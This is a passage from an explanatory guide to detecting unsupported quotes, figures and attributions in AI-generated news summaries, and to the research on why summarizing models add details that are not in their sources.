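| Justin Trudeau on a "stupid trade war" (ChatGPT) | "It's a very stupid thing to do" | No match, unless the program ignores quotation marks |
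| Volodymyr Zelensky calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair" (ChatGPT) | The same words from a minister, Yulia Svyrydenko | Exact match, wrong speaker |

The Trudeau quote shows why step 3 checks for quotation marks in the article. Several outlets had written that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only that word in quotation marks. A program that deletes all punctuation before searching would find "stupid trade war" in such an article and accept the quote.

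A near match should never count as a pass. In an answer about Turkey and the EU, Perplexity gave an unattributed quote that ended with "EU membership criteria remain unmet". The cited article attributed the statement to the European Parliament, which said the criteria "are not up for negotiation". In the English translation of the full quote, 17 of 19 words appear to be right, but the last two change its meaning. The count in step 4 mainly helps the editor find the passage with the real wording.

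Searching all the source articles, not just the cited one, prevents some false alarms. In an answer about the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley, Perplexity used a police quote that was missing from the BBC article it cited but present in another BBC article. If both articles are in the source set, the quote is supported and only the citation is wrong. If the second article isn't in the set, the quote is genuine but unsupported.

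#### What the quote test misses

If the article is in Swedish and the summary is in English, searching the article for a quote will find no match, even if the translation is perfect. The safest course is to find the original wording and have someone who reads both languages compare the two, or to drop the quotation marks and paraphrase.

Quotes shortened with ellipses need a separate rule. The program can split them at each ellipsis and check that the pieces appear in the same article in the same order, but it can't tell whether the omitted words included "not" or "unless". A very short quote, such as the single word "strict", will match something in almost any long article, so the program has to rely entirely on the speaker check.

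The test also checks only text in quotation marks. The US broadcaster NPR complained that Perplexity had mixed direct quotes with paraphrases and marked neither. A reverse search can find unmarked quotes by looking for any run of, say, eight words in the summary that also appears inside quotation marks in an article. No search of this kind can detect when a correct quote answers a different question from the one the summary implies.

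### Figures and dates

The BBC counted 45 wrong dates, numbers and other facts in the answers that cited its articles, about one for every five answers. Readers can't easily spot these errors. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) chose to study numbers in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* partly because readers don't notice a false one unless it is wildly off.

The remedy depends on where the number came from:

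- An invented number appears in no article, and no calculation produces it. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the article mentions one fraud victim who lost 5,000, and the summary has hundreds of customers losing more than 100,000.
- A miscopied number belongs to a fact that the article does contain. One assistant gave the Chrome browser's market share as 61% when it was 64.6%, and another put Liam Payne's death in 2023 when it was 2024.
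- An outdated number was right when the article appeared, like Copilot's 30 members of NATO.
- A calculated number appears in no article but follows from numbers that do. The Lomar articles support "three more than first reported", because the count of people hurt went from 12 to 15.

The first two are errors in any summary. An outdated number matches an old article, and whether it is acceptable depends on what the newer articles contain. A correct calculation is supported by the articles, but a program that only searches them for the figure will reject it.

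#### An early number checker

Zhao and colleagues built a program called HERMAN to check seven types of quantity: dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals such as "second", and plain counts. A summarizing model produced several candidate summaries of an article, and HERMAN picked the one whose quantities had the best support.

HERMAN was trained on single BBC articles from XSum, with a quantity in the human-written summary replaced by another of the same type from the article. It labelled about 71% of the replaced quantities correctly, and about 75% of the quantities it flagged were replacements. Those are modest scores for 2020, and swapped numbers may be easier or harder to spot than the wrong numbers models produce themselves.

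Their data also shows why searching the article for a quantity is not enough to check it. About 55% of XSum's summaries contain a quantity, but in the test set fewer than 16% had quantity words that also appear in the article. Some of the missing quantities were in the article in a different form. Others were only in its opening sentence, which XSum removes and uses as the summary.

#### A test for numbers

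A rule-based check can handle different forms without any training:

1. Extract every number and date from the summary, in digits or words, with its unit and what it counts: "15, people, hurt".
2. Convert both sides to one form. "4m euros" and "four million euros" become 4,000,000 EUR, and "a dozen" becomes 12. Miles become kilometres. "Yesterday" becomes a calendar date, counted from the article's publication date.
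3. Look for the same value and unit in every article.
4. Allow rounding. Round the article's number to the precision of the summary's number and see whether they agree. By this rule 65% is a fair version of 64.6%, and 61% is not.
5. If there is still no match, try to recompute the number as a sum, difference, ratio or percentage of numbers in the articles. Save the calculation so that a person can check it.
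6. List every other value that the articles give for the same thing, with the dates of the articles.

On the three numerical claims in the Lomar summary, the test gives these results:

| Claim | Direct match | Recalculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. The collapse hurt 15 people | Article B (Tuesday) | Not needed | Supported, with a warning: article A (Monday) has 12 |
| 6. Repairs will cost 4 million euros | Article C | Not needed | Supported |
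| 7. That is 20% over the first estimate | None | Needs two cost figures, and there is only one | Unsupported |

Claim 2 would not be safe if it read "at least 15", because article B gives 15 as the count, not a minimum. Rules should treat phrases such as "at least", "up to" and "nearly" as part of the number.

Claim 7 shows a flaw in step 5. The articles contain the numbers 12 and 15, and the difference between them, 3, is exactly 20% of 15. A program that tries every pair of numbers would therefore wrongly confirm a cost overrun from two counts of injured people. The risk of a chance match grows quickly with the length of the articles. Twenty numbers form 190 pairs, and each pair gives two percentage changes, one up and one down, so the program has 380 chances to match the figure by accident. It should combine only numbers that have the same unit and measure the same thing.

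Even a valid calculation can mislead. An injury count that goes from 12 to 15 has risen by 25%, but a summary that reports a 25% rise in injuries wrongly suggests that more people were hurt on Tuesday.

#### Right number, wrong meaning

The test compares only values, so a correct number can pass even when the summary attaches it to the wrong thing. In the BBC's tests, ChatGPT wrote that there had been only seven cases of bird flu in the UK and Europe, but seven was the number for the UK alone. Perplexity wrote that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, probably because a source mentioned his 25 years in power, four of which he spent as prime minister.

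In another answer, ChatGPT reported that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to analyse, so the proportion was 25 out of 29, or 86%, rather than the 11% that the answer implied. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example from a report on a volcano. More than a dozen people had died in an eruption in 2014, but the summary attributed deaths to the new eruption.

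To catch these errors, a person has to read the sentence around each matching number and check which place, period and group the number covers. For a percentage, they also have to check what total it is a percentage of. The work is manageable because the program has already found the sentence, and a short summary rarely contains more than a few numbers.

Breaking news needs the most care. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, observed that assistants often combine articles from different dates into one misleading account. The same risk exists when the assistant is given a set of articles about one event and doesn't have to search for them. Putting the date next to the figure ("15 by Tuesday") makes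 the summary safer.

### Attribution

Claim 5 in the Lomar summary, "Budget cuts delayed maintenance", leaves out the councillor who made the accusation. A word search can't detect this omission, because all four words appear in article C in the same order.

Hagar and colleagues call this "attribution drift from opinion to statement". In their test on TikTok documents, the tools sometimes used phrases such as "is seen as" without identifying who held the view. A reader then can't judge whether that person is an expert, an opponent or someone with money at stake.

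AI assistants can also attribute a statement to the wrong source. A Perplexity answer credited the UK's Covid-19 inquiry with calling the early response in Wales "passive, slow and disjointed". The words came from Kirsten Heaven, a lawyer for bereaved families, so the answer presented one party's argument as an official finding. Gemini named the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported the criticism.

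Xia and colleagues often saw merging in browser summaries, where "A said X" and "B said Y" become "A and B said X and Y". In the Lomar example, a merged sentence would be: "The ministry and an opposition councillor said that budget cuts delayed maintenance and that repairs would cost 4 million euros." Both claims are in the sources, but the one about budget cuts came only from the councillor and the repair cost only from the ministry. Merging is probably more likely when a summary covers several articles, because more speakers have to fit into the same few sentences.

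#### How common it is

The October 2025 study found significant problems with opinion and fact in 6% of answers, so lost attribution seems rare. In one of these answers, Copilot stated as fact the White House's account of how Donald Trump had calculated tariffs, although several economists had refuted it. The BBC's first round had found 23 cases in which an answer presented a commentator's opinion or only one side of a debate as fact. These were about 10% of the answers that cited the BBC, and more than half came from Perplexity.

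The 6% figure leaves out minor cases. In the browser study, attribution errors were the largest group, making up 58% of the sentences that contradicted the article. That study is closer to summarizing a given article, and it suggests that attribution should be among the first things an editor checks.

#### What a reader should look for

A program can at least flag sentences that may have lost their attribution. For each sentence in the summary, it finds the most similar sentence in the articles, then searches that sentence and the two before it for words such as "said", "claimed" or "according to". If it finds one and the summary has none, it flags the summary sentence. This rule catches claim 5 but misses claim 6, because article C has the wording "the ministry puts repairs at 4 million euros" and "puts" is unlikely to be on the list of verbs. It will also flag harmless sentences, such as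 one about an undisputed road closure that the police announced. Judge models can read for meaning and may do better, but they need an explicit instruction to treat a missing speaker as an error.

Hagar and colleagues suggest that readers ask who specifically made the claim, and whether the document makes the argument or just mentions the topic. The answers matter most when a sentence assigns blame, gives a cause or motive, or makes a prediction. Readers can also check whether anyone in the articles would object to the sentence as written, as whoever set the budget in Lomar probably would.

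Adjectives in AI summaries also need checking. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited the BBC when they described proposed limits on assisted dying as "strict". Kim Leadbeater, the MP who had introduced the bill, had used that word, and the answers left out the bill's opponents. In an answer about the Middle East, Perplexity called Israel's actions "aggressive" and Iran's missile attack "calculated", although none of its sources had described them that way.

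The BBC found that AI assistants often ended their answers with a short conclusion that they didn't attribute to anyone. Copilot ended an answer about Keir Starmer's promises to voters by calling them "a comprehensive plan". Three of the four sources it listed were BBC articles, so a reader could easily have mistaken the praise for the BBC's view.

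## Why models go beyond the articles

Researchers have proposed several causes for unsupported details: knowledge the model picked up in training, training on summaries that already contain such details, the length and order of the text, heavy rewording, and the merging of several articles. One faulty sentence can have more than one cause. Support for these explanations ranges from experiments on models' internal workings to conjecture, and most of the evidence comes from summaries of single articles.

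### Knowledge from training

A language model writes a summary one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next:

P(next token | instruction, articles, summary so far; parameters)

A model's parameters are the numbers that developers adjust during training, and they carry what the model has learned from other text. The articles and the parameters both affect the probability of each word, but that probability can't be used to tell how much each contributed. For example, BART could add Juncker's first name because "Jean-Claude" often comes before "Juncker" in other text.

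#### The balloon broadcast

In a 2023 example from *Hallucination In Summarization*, the GDELT Project, which monitors news media, gave ChatGPT the transcript of an American evening news program in pieces and asked it to refine its summary each time. The program reported that a Chinese balloon was over the United States and that the US had not yet acted. After the third prompt, ChatGPT wrote that China had shot down an American weather balloon the week before.

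The summary also added a story about a Chinese hypersonic missile that was not in the broadcast. The details resembled 2021 reports in The Guardian and the Financial Times. The summary used the British spellings "defences" and "destabilising", although the program was American, so the text probably came from the model's training data.

GDELT repeated the prompts five times. Four of the new runs contained other inventions, such as a claim that the balloon belonged to China's Beidou navigation system, and the fifth dropped the balloon from its last summary. The inventions always appeared at the third prompt. A similar test a month earlier had produced none, so the problem may have come from a change to ChatGPT or from chance. The result applies to a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old.

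#### Too little text to summarize

The GDELT Project's *Hallucinating Detail In Simple Summaries* used a transcript of two one-sentence stories, one saying that Donald Trump was running for president again and the other that Joe Biden would visit China to discuss Ukraine. The prompt asked for a title, a description and a summary of each story, which is more text than the information in two sentences can fill. Bison-32K, a Google model from 2023, added the year 2024, Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate, campaign slogans and a meeting with Xi Jinping.

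Telling the model to use only the transcript made almost no difference, and setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero didn't help much either. At a temperature of 0.99, the model added a third story, about a winter storm. Some of the additions were true, such as Trump having announced his campaign at Mar-a-Lago. This is a single toy example with an old model, but it suggests that a fixed format can lead a model to pad its summary when an article is short.

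#### When the article and the training disagree

Knowledge from training can also override the article. In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023), Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested PEGASUS, a summarization model whose training data ended before 2020. Given a 2021 article about President Biden, it called him "Vice President". It also named David Cameron as prime minister in a summary of a 2020 article that mentioned Boris Johnson.

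The researchers chose articles about politicians whose jobs had changed, so their rates are close to a worst case. For BBC articles from 2020 to 2022, about 40% of PEGASUS summaries had outdated details, compared with 33% for a similar model without the initial training on general text. The gap could be chance, because the test used at most 150 articles. The general training greatly reduced other errors, such as details that nobody could verify, which fell from 68% of summaries to 24%. It seems to help overall, even though it is the source of some outdated facts.

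#### Measuring reliance on the articles

Work from October 2026 looks for this cause inside the model. At each position in the text, a model holds a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer and finally converts into probabilities for the next token. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, studied the part of the hidden state that has almost no direct effect on that final conversion. They call it the dark space, and they measure its share of the hidden state:

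dark matter ratio = size of the dark part ÷ size of the whole hidden state

To find out what this part of the hidden state does, the researchers shuffled it between positions in the text and left the rest alone. They then gave the models passages containing a planted claim that contradicts real-world knowledge, and checked whether the models still favored the passage's answer. As a control, they shuffled a different part of the hidden state that affected general text prediction about equally.

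| Model and test | Unchanged | Control shuffled | Dark part shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prefers the passage's answer | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, recalls facts about cities with no passage | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prefers the passage's answer | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalls facts about cities with no passage | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shuffling the dark part made both models rely less on the passage but barely changed their recall of facts. Increasing its size made them rely more on the passage. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model and observed the result.

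However, a plausible wrong answer that was neither in the passage nor learned in training gained about as much probability as the true answer the models had learned. When a model stops following the source, it may therefore write whatever sounds likely rather than simply recall what it learned, which would help explain why so many unsupported details are false.

The same measurement is much less useful for finding errors in summaries. Kuleshova and colleagues combined it with a score for how strongly stored knowledge changes the prediction, and tested the resulting detector on summaries of single news articles by open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. Given one faithful and one unfaithful summary, the detector would rank the unfaithful one as riskier 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. It also needs the model's internal numbers,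 which users of ChatGPT or Gemini can't access.

#### How many errors this explains

Outside knowledge probably accounts for a minority of errors. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from 2024 and earlier, and its summarization task used single CNN/DailyMail articles. In the stronger models' summaries, 83% of the errors examined came from mishandling the article's own text, and 17% came from adding outside facts.

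In the browser study by Xia and colleagues, 28 of the 163 faulty sentences found by hand (also 17%) contained accurate background or a made-up claim. The two studies sorted errors differently, so the exact match is a coincidence, but both suggest that most mistakes start with something in the article.

### Training on summaries with unsupported details

Developers can specialize a model for summarization by training it further on articles paired with reference summaries. This training raises the probability of each word in the reference summary. If the reference summary contains a name that the article lacks, the model can only guess it, so the training encourages guessing.

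Reference summaries often contain unsupported details. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human references with summaries by five models. When the checkers could use only the source document, all five models scored higher than the humans, whose score was 0.052 below the models' average. One reason appears in SciNews, a dataset that pairs research papers with summaries for the general public. The summary writers often explain a finding with correct background that isn't in the paper. XSum's references are the opening sentences removed from the articles, so they can also contain details missing from the text given to the model.

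#### The multilingual study

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of such training in *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models on summarizing documents across six languages, often with the summary in a different language from the document. The documents came from eight datasets and covered news, how-to guides, encyclopedia articles, dialogue and technology. The researchers then trained the open models on 19,530 pairs of documents and summaries from these datasets.

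By the usual automatic scores, the training was a great success. For Vicuna-13B-16k, a score for word overlap with the reference rose from 22.9 to 38.0, well above GPT-4's 25.7. But when human evaluators checked 100 samples, they found more errors of some kinds:

| Percentage of summaries with | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B, before | Llama 2 13B, after | Vicuna 13B, before | Vicuna 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
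| Events that can't be inferred from the document | 8 | 17 | 23 | 12 | 17 |
| The right event with wrong details | 3 | 13 | 18 | 8 | 16 |
| An action or relation that contradicts the document | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| The wrong person, place or thing | 3 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 6 |

Invented events and wrong details became more common in both models, while wrong names became less common. With only 100 samples per model, each of these changes could be due to chance. The result suggests that the training may increase errors, and Wang and colleagues write only that it "might" do so. They conjecture that the models learn to add background because human writers do, but they didn't test this by removing the unsupported details from the training summaries and training again.

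The overlap score is a poor check for unsupported details because it gives a summary credit for matching the reference summary, even where the reference includes details that are not in the articles.

#### Two meanings of instruction tuning

Wang and colleagues call this training "instruction tuning" because they wrote each pair as a request and an answer. It is much narrower than the general instruction tuning that Llama 2 and Vicuna had received before the experiment, so the study doesn't show that general instruction tuning causes unsupported details. Wang and colleagues also label the untrained condition "zero-shot", although its prompts contained examples.

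The older results from Cheang and colleagues fit the same explanation. On recent BBC articles, 61% of summaries by a PEGASUS model trained on XSum had unsupported details. For a version trained on CNN/DailyMail and tested on recent CNN articles, the figure was 10%. But the two tests used different articles, and XSum's summaries reword the text much more, so the references are not the only possible cause of the difference.

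Most people who write prompts never train a model and can't see which summaries its developers used to train it. A newsroom that trains a model on its own archive faces the risk more directly, because its editors' summaries may include facts they knew from earlier coverage.

### Length and position

#### The end of the summary

Long summaries tend to become less faithful toward the end. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini on single documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They divided each summary into five equal parts, split the sentences into individual claims, and used a program to score how well the document supported each claim. To measure the decline, they subtracted the last part's score from the average score of the first four.

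These are the scores for long summaries of Wikipedia documents of about 7,000 tokens, with a requested length of 1,400 to 1,750 words:

| Model | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 7.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | −2.3 points |

For Llama, the measure fell 7.5 points, from an average of 0.695 over the first four parts to 0.62. In another experiment at the same document length, it fell 10.3 points, so small differences in this measure mean little. Every model except Mistral showed the pattern. It also appeared, though less strongly, in summaries of 100 to 200 words, and document length made little difference. Belem and colleagues found a similar decline in lists drawn from several news articles.

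One possible explanation for the decline is that any summary puts its less important and less certain material last. Yang and colleagues tested this on human-written reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail. Scores for these summaries dipped in the middle but recovered by the end, so the decline isn't inherent to summaries.

The researchers prefer an explanation based on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. When Llama wrote the last sentence of a summary, it put almost four times as much weight on its own earlier text as it did when writing the first and middle sentences. Mistral's weights were similar throughout. If a model relies more on its own earlier sentences, it relies less on the source, and an early error can lead to others.

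This is still a correlation, and it rests mainly on a contrast between two small models that differ in many other ways. To test for causation, researchers would have to change the attention weights directly and see whether the errors changed. The documents were mostly encyclopedia entries, research papers and government reports, and the clearest declines were in summaries far longer than most news summaries.

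#### The middle of the source set

The order of the articles may also matter. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral on six datasets, among them Multi-News, DiverseSumm and SummHay. They used the program MiniCheck to score how well each article supported each summary sentence, then credited the sentence to the highest-scoring article. Without this step, a faithful sentence taken from one of five articles would count as unfaithful to the other four.

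On Multi-News, sentences based on the first and last articles were generally more faithful than those based on the middle ones. On DiverseSumm, the trend was closer to a straight line. The researchers also changed the position of the most important articles. This had a small effect on Multi-News, where the average score was 83.5 with those articles first, 81.0 with them in the middle and 83.1 with them last. On SummHay, which has much larger source sets, the score was 66.4 with them first and 85.5 with them last. Wan and colleagues suggest that models concentrate on the end when the input is very long.

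The news results depend on MiniCheck, a checker that agreed poorly with human judgments. Its balanced accuracy was 54.7% on Multi-News and 43.5% on DiverseSumm, while guessing would give 50% on either. The researchers found similar trends with a checker based on GPT-4o, but its two best methods reached only 52% to 60% on these datasets. The order effect is therefore plausible for news, but the checkers are too inaccurate to establish its size.

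Telling GPT-4o to focus on the middle documents raised its faithfulness to the middle document on every dataset except DiverseSumm, where it improved faithfulness to the sixth document instead of the fifth. So any weakness with middle documents isn't a fixed limit on what the model can read.

#### Merging partial summaries

A common way to handle many articles is to summarize each one separately and then merge the results. Wan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, merging the summaries either two at a time or all at once. They also tried updating a single summary with each new article. These methods produced less faithful summaries than a single prompt with all the articles, except when updating was used on a dataset of scientific papers.

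When updating a summary, the model also tended either to keep the existing version or to replace it with material from the newest document. On several datasets, nothing from the middle documents remained. GDELT's balloon test used a similar chain of updates.

Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about merging. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized a long document in chunks and combined the results, the decline at the end shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0, and the last part's score rose from 0.64 to 0.75.

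Both results can be right. Yang and colleagues wanted summaries of well over 1,000 words, and chunking replaces one long piece of writing with several short ones. A summary of five news articles is usually short, so it gains little from chunking and still goes through a second round of rewriting. That round also uses summaries that may omit dates and speakers. No experiment has separated these factors, but the results from Wan and colleagues are more relevant to a short summary of a few articles.

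### Rewording

A summary made only of copied sentences can't contain a new name or number, but any paraphrase can change the meaning, as when a browser turned "Russian minorities" into "Russian-speaking minorities". A 2024 study of pruning, which makes a model smaller by setting some of its parameters to zero, offers indirect evidence that paraphrasing contributes to unsupported details.

Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, removed half the parameters from five models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They used two methods that remove the parameters with the least effect on the model's output. The models then summarized single documents from five datasets, three of them drawn from CNN/DailyMail. Automatic checkers scored the summaries for faithfulness, and the researchers compared the scores as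 a ratio:

hallucination risk ratio = original model's faithfulness score ÷ pruned model's faithfulness score

A ratio below 1 means the pruned model was more faithful. The ratio was significantly below 1 in 284 of 300 comparisons. The pruned models' summaries also shared more words with the source.

People then compared summaries of 100 news articles without knowing which model had written them:

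| Number of cases in which this summary was worse | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More unsupported content | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| More important omissions | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| More repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The improvement for Llama 2 is too large to attribute to chance, but the improvement for Mistral is not. Both pruned models left out more information and repeated themselves more.

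Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge, making the model depend more on the article. If they are right, the drop in unsupported details may be due as much to the loss of knowledge from training as to less paraphrasing, since the experiment changed both at once. Copied sentences may also be easier to confirm with automatic checkers, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

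Copying doesn't explain the whole improvement either. In the Llama 2 models, word overlap with the source fell until about 30% of the parameters were removed, then rose, but the estimated risk was already falling before the overlap rose. For Llama 2 13B with one pruning method, the ratio was 0.98 with 10% of the parameters removed, 0.90 with 30% and 0.73 with 50%.

The study somewhat supports staying close to the articles' wording where a small change matters, as with a legal charge or a cause of death. But copied wording can still mislead, as the claim about budget cuts does in the Lomar summary.

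### Merging articles

Articles about the same event share many names, places and words, which makes it easy to join pieces that don't belong together. In the Lomar example, this could happen in several ways:

- **Speakers.** "Mayor Ana Ruiz said that budget cuts delayed maintenance" combines the mayor from article A with the councillor's accusation from article C.
- **Dates.** "An inspection on Tuesday found rust" combines the 2019 inspection with the day article B appeared.
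- **Events.** If another article described a fatal bridge collapse in a different town, a summary might report deaths in Lomar.

The opposite can also happen. "Collapses hurt 12 people on Monday and 15 on Tuesday" turns two counts from one accident into two accidents.

Models may misattribute statements because they write by predicting the next word. After "Ruiz said that", both her own statement and the councillor's accusation would be natural continuations, and both are in the prompt. To choose correctly, the model has to keep track of which speaker and article each statement belongs to. This may become harder as similar statements accumulate, but the studies of attention and context use described above didn't test this.

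Such errors are well documented. Xia and colleagues found browser summaries that merged speakers, and Yle reported that assistants mixed articles from different dates. But each browser summary covered only one article, so merging can happen with a single source. These findings also don't show how often merging happens with several articles, or whether the rate rises with each article added.

An evaluation can easily miss this problem. *NTS-CoT* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for creating news timelines that summarizes each article, groups the summaries by event and then merges each group. In a preliminary check of 1,500 articles, volunteers found unfaithful content in 28.6% of the single-article summaries. They also found missing information in 23.7% of 300 merged summaries. The researchers defined a hallucination at the merging stage as an omission or a repetition, so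 they had no separate category for two events fused into one.

Their remedy for omissions could even introduce false links, because the system prompts the model to find causal relationships between the summaries in a group and add them to the text. In their example, "Saleh arrives in the United States" becomes "Saleh arrives in the United States for medical treatment". The added detail is useful if an article gives that reason. With the Lomar articles, the same step could produce the false link between the rust and the budget cuts.

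Human evaluators judged the new system's summaries more faithful than an earlier system's in about 68% of cases, so the method as a whole may well help. But that comparison doesn't measure how often the system merges the wrong facts. A direct test would put two similar events with different dates and speakers into the same source set, vary the number of articles, and count how often the system swaps those details.

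## What example summaries in the prompt do to faithfulness

Example summaries can make a capable model less faithful. In the most direct test, published in 2023, adding five BBC examples to the prompt lowered one leading model's faithfulness score from 0.97 to 0.77. Five examples from CNN and the Daily Mail made almost no difference to the same model, but greatly improved older models that couldn't yet summarize on request. Each summary in the test covered a single article. No published experiment seems to have repeated the test with recent models and several news articles, so any conclusion about summaries of several articles is partly an inference.

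### The test with and without examples

Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models on 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum. Six came from OpenAI: three sizes of plain GPT-3 and three instruction-tuned versions (Instruct Ada, Instruct Curie and Instruct Davinci). The other four came from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and Tsinghua University. All ten received prompts with five examples, but only OpenAI's six also received prompts without examples, so we can see what the examples changed only for those six.

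Prompts with and without examples both asked for a three-sentence summary of each CNN/DailyMail article and a one-sentence summary of each XSum article. The examples were articles from the same dataset, each with its reference summary. The researchers picked the XSum examples by hand because random sampling sometimes produced unreadable articles.

Three crowd workers rated each summary. They judged faithfulness as yes or no, so a score of 0.97 means that 97% of the judgments were favorable. They also rated coherence and relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the faithfulness scores for OpenAI's models:

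| Model | CNN/DailyMail, no examples | CNN/DailyMail, five examples | XSum, no examples | XSum, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Instruct Curie | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Instruct Ada | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.26 | Empty outputs |

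With 100 articles per dataset, the 20-point drop for Instruct Davinci on XSum has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, so it is hard to attribute to chance, as are the drops for Instruct Curie and Instruct Ada. The 11-point drop for the largest plain GPT-3 could be due to chance, as could all the small changes for the instruction-tuned models on CNN/DailyMail.

On XSum, Instruct Davinci's summaries were less faithful but more coherent when the prompt included examples. Their coherence score rose from 4.41 to 4.83, while their relevance score barely changed. An editor who judged the summaries without reading the articles would probably have concluded that the examples helped.

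The test's main weakness is that it used only five examples per dataset. A different five might have produced a larger or smaller drop. The models are also several generations old, and current ones may be better at following an instruction that conflicts with the examples in the prompt.

### Learning the task and learning the faults

Without examples, plain GPT-3 often wrote something irrelevant instead of following the instruction. Five finished summaries in the prompt showed it what kind of text should come next, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version's faithfulness score on CNN/DailyMail rose from 0.29 to 0.97. The larger instruction-tuned models could already summarize without examples and scored 0.97 and 0.99, so adding examples could lower their scores but barely raise them.

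Whether examples in the prompt reduced faithfulness depended on the dataset. The same crowd workers also rated the reference summaries, giving them 0.84 for faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail and 0.37 on XSum. If the examples were typical of their datasets, about three of the five XSum summaries in the prompt contained unsupported details, compared with about one of the five from CNN/DailyMail.

News stories often give the place and the number of victims only in the opening sentence, which XSum removes. An invented example in the same style shows the problem:

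```
Article: The fire started in a ground-floor kitchen at about 3 a.m.
Crews from two stations put it out within an hour.
Summarise the article in one sentence.
Summary: Two people have died in a fire at a block of flats in Marrow.
```

The article doesn't mention the deaths, the block of flats or the town. After five such pairs, the most natural continuation is a sentence with a place and a death toll, even when the new article doesn't give them and the model has to guess.

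Scores were lower with more exposure to the references. PEGASUS, which had trained on XSum's references, scored 0.57, between Instruct Davinci with five examples (0.77) and the references themselves (0.37). But PEGASUS is a different and smaller model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the references from that of the model.

The models didn't copy every fault they saw. CNN/DailyMail's references are joined bullet points, and raters gave them only 3.20 for coherence. Instruct Davinci scored 4.13 after seeing five of them, almost the same as its 4.15 without examples. It also stayed much more faithful than the references. The difference from XSum is probably that many XSum summaries add the same kinds of facts missing from the articles, so a model can learn to do the same, while the errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries are too occasional to generalize from.

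The largest plain GPT-3 seems to have learned the task from XSum's example summaries but also picked up their faults. With these examples in the prompt, its coherence score rose from 2.78 to 4.69, but its faithfulness score fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

Zhang and colleagues blame the instruction-tuned models' decline in faithfulness on the poor reference summaries used as examples. That is the best explanation of their results, but they didn't test it by replacing those summaries with good ones.

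### Other explanations for the drop

#### One-sentence summaries

Summary length can't explain the drop here, since the zero-shot prompt also asked for one sentence and Instruct Davinci still scored 0.97. Researchers often attribute errors on XSum to its format, though. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, for instance, calls models "notoriously prone to hallucination" on XSum because it requires a single, heavily reworded sentence.

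#### More rewording

The examples may also have led the models to paraphrase more. *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) describes rewording and faithfulness as normally opposed. It found that dataset references often contain more new word sequences than summaries written to expert guidelines, partly because the references include incorrect facts. It calls this "fake high-abstraction," meaning that the wording looks original because some of the content didn't come from the article.

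Zhang and colleagues have evidence that people can reword heavily and remain faithful. They paid six freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words, then compared the results with zero-shot summaries of similar length by Instruct Davinci:

| Measure | Freelance writers | Instruct Davinci |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the summary's words that also appear in the article | 0.81 | 0.92 |
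| Average length of copied passages | 2.07 | 12.1 |
| Faithfulness | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The writers never copied a whole sentence, yet their faithfulness score was only 5 points lower, a gap that could be chance. So heavy rewording doesn't have to produce scores as low as the 0.37 of XSum's references. But the writers had the advantage of working from the full BBC articles, including the opening sentence that XSum removes. A language model may also make more mistakes than a careful writer when it paraphrases, so rewording could still account for part of the drop.

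If examples do push a model toward rewording, it is doubtful that readers benefit. Annotators who compared more and less heavily reworded summaries judged the more reworded one more informative only 51.1% of the time.

#### Very short example articles

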